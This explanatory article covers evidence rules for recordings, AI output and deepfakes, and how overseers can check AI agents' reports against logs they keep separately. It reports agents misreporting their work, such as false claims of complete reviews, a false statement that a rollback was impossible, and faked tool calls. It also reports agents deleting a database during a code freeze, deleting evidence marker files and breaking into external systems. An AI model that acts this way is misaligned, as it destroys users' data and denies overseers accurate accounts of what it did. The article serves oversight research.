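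This case was fairly easy because the defence disclosed the enhancement and the original still existed. If your phone sharpens the crash video as it records, there may be no earlier version to show the jury. The use of ordinary viewing tools can be disputed too. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, the defence objected that zooming in on an iPad might add pixels. The judge said the prosecutors had to prove that it wouldn't, and they played the video at its normal size. Quinn Emanuel cite both cases as evidence that American courts lack a uniform standard.

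### American rules on recordings and AI output

A party who wants to show a recording to a jury in a US federal court only has to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party claims. If you saw a car crash, for example, you could provide that evidence by testifying that the recording shows the crash as you saw it. The other side can still argue that the recording is false.

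That method has a weakness if you watched the clip before giving your first statement. Your memory may now come partly from the clip, so when you check the clip against your memory, you may be partly comparing the clip with itself.

A qualified person can also certify a recording in writing. The table gives the main rules and two drafts that the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering.

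| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is | In force |
| 902(13) | A certificate that an electronic system produces accurate results | In force |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a digital copy matches the original, usually because their hashes are the same | In force |
| 707 | For AI output that amounts to expert opinion, proof that it is reliable | Draft |
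| 901(c) | Evidence that AI fabricated an item, then proof that the item is more likely than not authentic | Draft |

The hash certificate saves a party from bringing a technician to court to confirm that a copy is exact. If somebody edited the crash video before the police copied it, both files will have the same hash and the certificate will still be correct. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the certificate for systems covers authenticity, but the other side can still object that the output is unreliable.

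Rule 707 would deal with that second question. A human expert has to show that their methods are reliable, but a party might avoid this by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Under the revised draft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its result. The notes to the draft suggest that judges also ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the result, all of which would have been useful for subpostmasters to know.

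Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it was too early for a rule, or that the first draft's phrase "machine-generated" was too broad.

Under Rule 901(c), which concerns deepfakes, anyone who called your crash video a fake would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that AI had fabricated it. If they did, the party using the video would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Your testimony that the video looked right would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a witness "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake.

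In May 2026 the committee held both drafts back for more study, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) puts the number surveyed at 931, which makes the share about 1.6 percent. Few parties have therefore raised the issue in front of these judges, but the survey can't measure how many fakes went unchallenged.

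The committee scheduled a symposium on the drafts for October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 is years away. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule couldn't take effect for more than three years.

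### When people call a true recording fake

People can also dismiss a genuine recording by claiming it could be a deepfake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. After the engineer Walter Huang died in a Tesla that was driving on Autopilot, his family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks on the system's safety. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and couldn't confirm that he had made the remarks. The judge found this argument "deeply troubling", because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public.

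A lawyer can also cast doubt on an ordinary person's evidence by claiming it is fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a defence lawyer in New York State told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defence, but the judge overturned the verdict in 2021, as Furman reports. In another case, judges refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

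These decisions help only if a judge steps in. A juror may already doubt recordings in general, as listeners in the voice study often doubted genuine clips. Experiments suggest that video is still somewhat harder to dismiss than a written report. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno asked more than 15,000 Americans about real scandals in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but had little effect on those who had seen it on video. Jurors today might react differently, because the data were collected before convincing AI video was common and came from surveys about politicians rather than trials.

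The draft deepfake rule would require a party to offer evidence of fabrication before the court looked into it. This would protect true recordings from unsupported accusations, but it could be hard on someone who faces a fake. If a video shows you driving the car that hit the cyclist and you know you were on the pavement, your memory may be all you have at first, and you may not be able to afford a forensic expert. A broad claim of "deepfake" clearly isn't enough under the draft, but the rule doesn't settle whether your own sworn account of where you were would be.

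## People who oversee AI systems through records the systems keep

You may also have to account for something you approved at work. Suppose you manage a clinic's patient list, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) offers to tidy it. Its summary reads "Merged 40 duplicate records, all checks passed", and you click Approve. Four months later a patient's record is missing, and your manager asks what you saw, what the agent told you and what you agreed to.

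You remember approving something about duplicates. You would have to look up the rest, and the agent may have written much of what you find. The subpostmasters also depended on records held by Horizon, the system they were disputing, but Horizon didn't write fluent explanations of its own work.

### From the action to the record of your approval

Five links connect what the agent did with the evidence of what you approved.

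| Link | At the clinic | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent merges or deletes patient records | Yes, this is its task |
| Raw log | A list of every command and its result | Only if the log is somewhere the agent can edit |
| Summary | "Merged 40 duplicate records, all checks passed" | Yes, the agent writes it |
| Human decision | You click Approve | No, but the summary influences it |
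| Record of the decision | A line in the clinic's change history | Yes, if the agent can update that history |

The raw log differs from the summary because the software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, records each action as it happens. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) check agents' reports against this kind of record.

Even a raw log contains some of the agent's own prose. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 agent sessions from the programming site GitHub, includes the agent's reasoning text as well as every command and its result. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the tests passed, that is still a claim, and the test program's output is better evidence.

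### Two false accounts

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). According to posts by its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked.

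The stored version of the database showed that the data still existed. Asking the agent was the easiest check, but anyone who relied on its answer alone would have given up the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but the details of what the agent told its user come mainly from Lemkin.

Schwartz's *Vibe physics* (2026), a physicist's first-hand account, describes the checking in much more detail. Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation, using only typed instructions. The work followed a written plan of 102 tasks. When Claude said it was ready for the second stage, the plan showed that it had finished only seven of the 14 tasks in the first.

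A later false result was harder to catch. Schwartz had asked for a graph with an uncertainty band based on three kinds of variation. Claude left out one kind because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. The graph looked excellent, but comparing what Claude had done with Schwartz's instructions, the record of what the graph should have contained, showed that it was wrong.

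Asking Claude to check its own work didn't solve the problem. It sometimes reported verifying things it hadn't checked, and one of its "verification" documents contained terms that weren't in the paper. Schwartz had it write out every calculation in full, gave the calculations to models from two other companies, and then went through them personally. All three models had missed something in a few places, so their agreement didn't guarantee that a calculation was correct.

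Schwartz, an expert, chose a problem with a checkable answer, and the resulting paper was sound. Few people who approve an agent's work could repeat it step by step, so they need records that let them check the important claims without redoing everything.

### How often reports mislead

Opus 4.5 is several versions old, but newer agents also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit. They then used the transcripts to see which files each agent had looked at, counting a file if even one line unique to it appeared in the transcript.

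The agent did not look at every file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of these defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had looked at every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to all work.

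Two studies of real programming sessions seem to give conflicting estimates of how often coding agents misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in 1.8 percent of 4,788 sessions from the same public collection, and in 0.1 percent of sessions at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

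Most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Yang and colleagues included any claim about the work that went beyond the evidence, while Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent reported, with a green tick, that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that was failing. The agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning text a few lines earlier in the log.

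A report can also be accurate but leave out too much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a summary that listed them all would be too long. But when agents departed from their plans, the order of events their reports implied tended to be closer to the plan than to what they had done.

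In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the missing information a reader could recover. They gave an AI model different records of 37 programming tasks and asked it 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failures and remaining risks.

| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 74% |
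| The full record | 93% |

The gap between the reports and the full record was still about 36 points for questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor. In one session, the agent noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other device, but its reports didn't convey this.

The agents themselves answered 94 percent of Xu and colleagues' questions correctly. So before approving the merge at the clinic, it is worth asking the agent what failed, what it left undone and what could still go wrong. The answers still need checking, as Lemkin's experience shows, but they may help you decide where to look.

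### Logs outside the agent's reach

A raw log is most reliable when separate software writes it and the agent can't change it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the agent's workspace isn't enough. The researchers planted code in projects that agents worked on, and it ran in 62 trials. The agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of those trials. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed it had run two, six and 19 times.

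The code left a marker file, but an agent deleted it in one trial and overwrote it with a task summary in another. Anyone who examined only the finished workspace could have concluded that nothing had happened. The independent file-system log recorded the earlier events in both cases.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some reason to think ordinary logs are useful. A version from before July 2026 listed 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these incidents had effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the list depends largely on what companies chose to report.

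That July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Even a tamper-evident log would preserve an entry that was false from the start. The clinic should therefore get its log directly from the database and send a copy to an account the agent can't use.

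### What you saw and what you agreed to

A complete log of the agent's actions doesn't show what was on your screen when you approved them. Some dashboards could generate a new summary each time you open them, so the version your manager reads four months later may include a warning that yours didn't. A snapshot taken when you click Approve solves this by saving the summary, the attached changes and the question beside the button.

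The snapshot should also preserve the layout. If the list of 40 patients was behind a "Show details" link, saving the whole list without the link would suggest you had seen it. Even a perfect snapshot shows only what the system displayed. To record what you read and understood, you need a short note in your own words, such as:

*"Approved merging duplicate patients. Read the summary, didn't open the list. Assumed there was a backup."*

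This note is useful because it records what you didn't check. If you write it before you know how the merge turned out, later explanations can't influence it. As with the dictated note about the dinner, it is best to keep the original wording, because an assistant that tidied it might change "assumed there was a backup" to "confirmed the backup".

Keeping the original request also helps. In *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose shopping agent had ordered 72 eggs. The agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that the list didn't include eggs, and the agent withdrew the explanation. The story rests on Smith's screenshots, but it shows how you can use your own list to disprove a plausible explanation.

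None of these studies of agents measured whether snapshots or decision notes help people reconstruct an approval. The case for keeping them comes from the experiments on altered records, which used word lists and films instead of workplace decisions. Someone who expects blame can also write a self-serving note, which is one reason to keep the snapshot with it.

### Spot checks against the raw log

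To check a claim in a summary, you look for the log entry that must exist if the claim is true. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study reported "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would have sent them. For the claim "all checks passed" at the clinic, the log should contain a check that ran after the merge and its result.

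If you choose reports at random and always recognise a bad one, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of bad reports)ⁿ

Here n is the number of reports you check. If 37 percent contain a false or unsupported claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, five checks give you a 90 percent chance of finding one. For severe cases, at Zhang's rate of 1.8 percent, five checks give you a 9 percent chance, and you would need 127 to reach 90 percent.

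You can therefore use random checks to learn whether an agent's summaries are generally careless, but they are a poor way to find a rare disaster. Checking every action that would be hard to undo makes more sense. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3 percent of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so a person could review all of these without reading the rest.

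Software can do some of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report and the log behind it, then quotes the evidence for each verdict. On 419 real reports it scored 93 percent on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports and penalises both misses and false alarms. The same AI model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

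Another automated check did much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model to judge claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, and compared 99 of its verdicts with a human reader's. The model marked 67 percent of the claims as supported, while the human accepted 36 percent. Before relying on such a checker, an organisation should compare a sample of the checker's verdicts with a careful human reading of the same logs.

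### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on logs and oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to select job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't covered. The main duties are:

- **Logging (Article 12):** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
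- **Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26):** the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26):** the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

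These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act does not generally require organisations to save what an overseer saw or to have the overseer explain a decision in their own words. But for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 12 requires the log to include when someone used the system, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

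Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require logs to be tamper-evident or stored where the system can't alter them. And the six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, an employer that kept its logs for only six may have just a summary and the recruiter's memory of agreeing with it.
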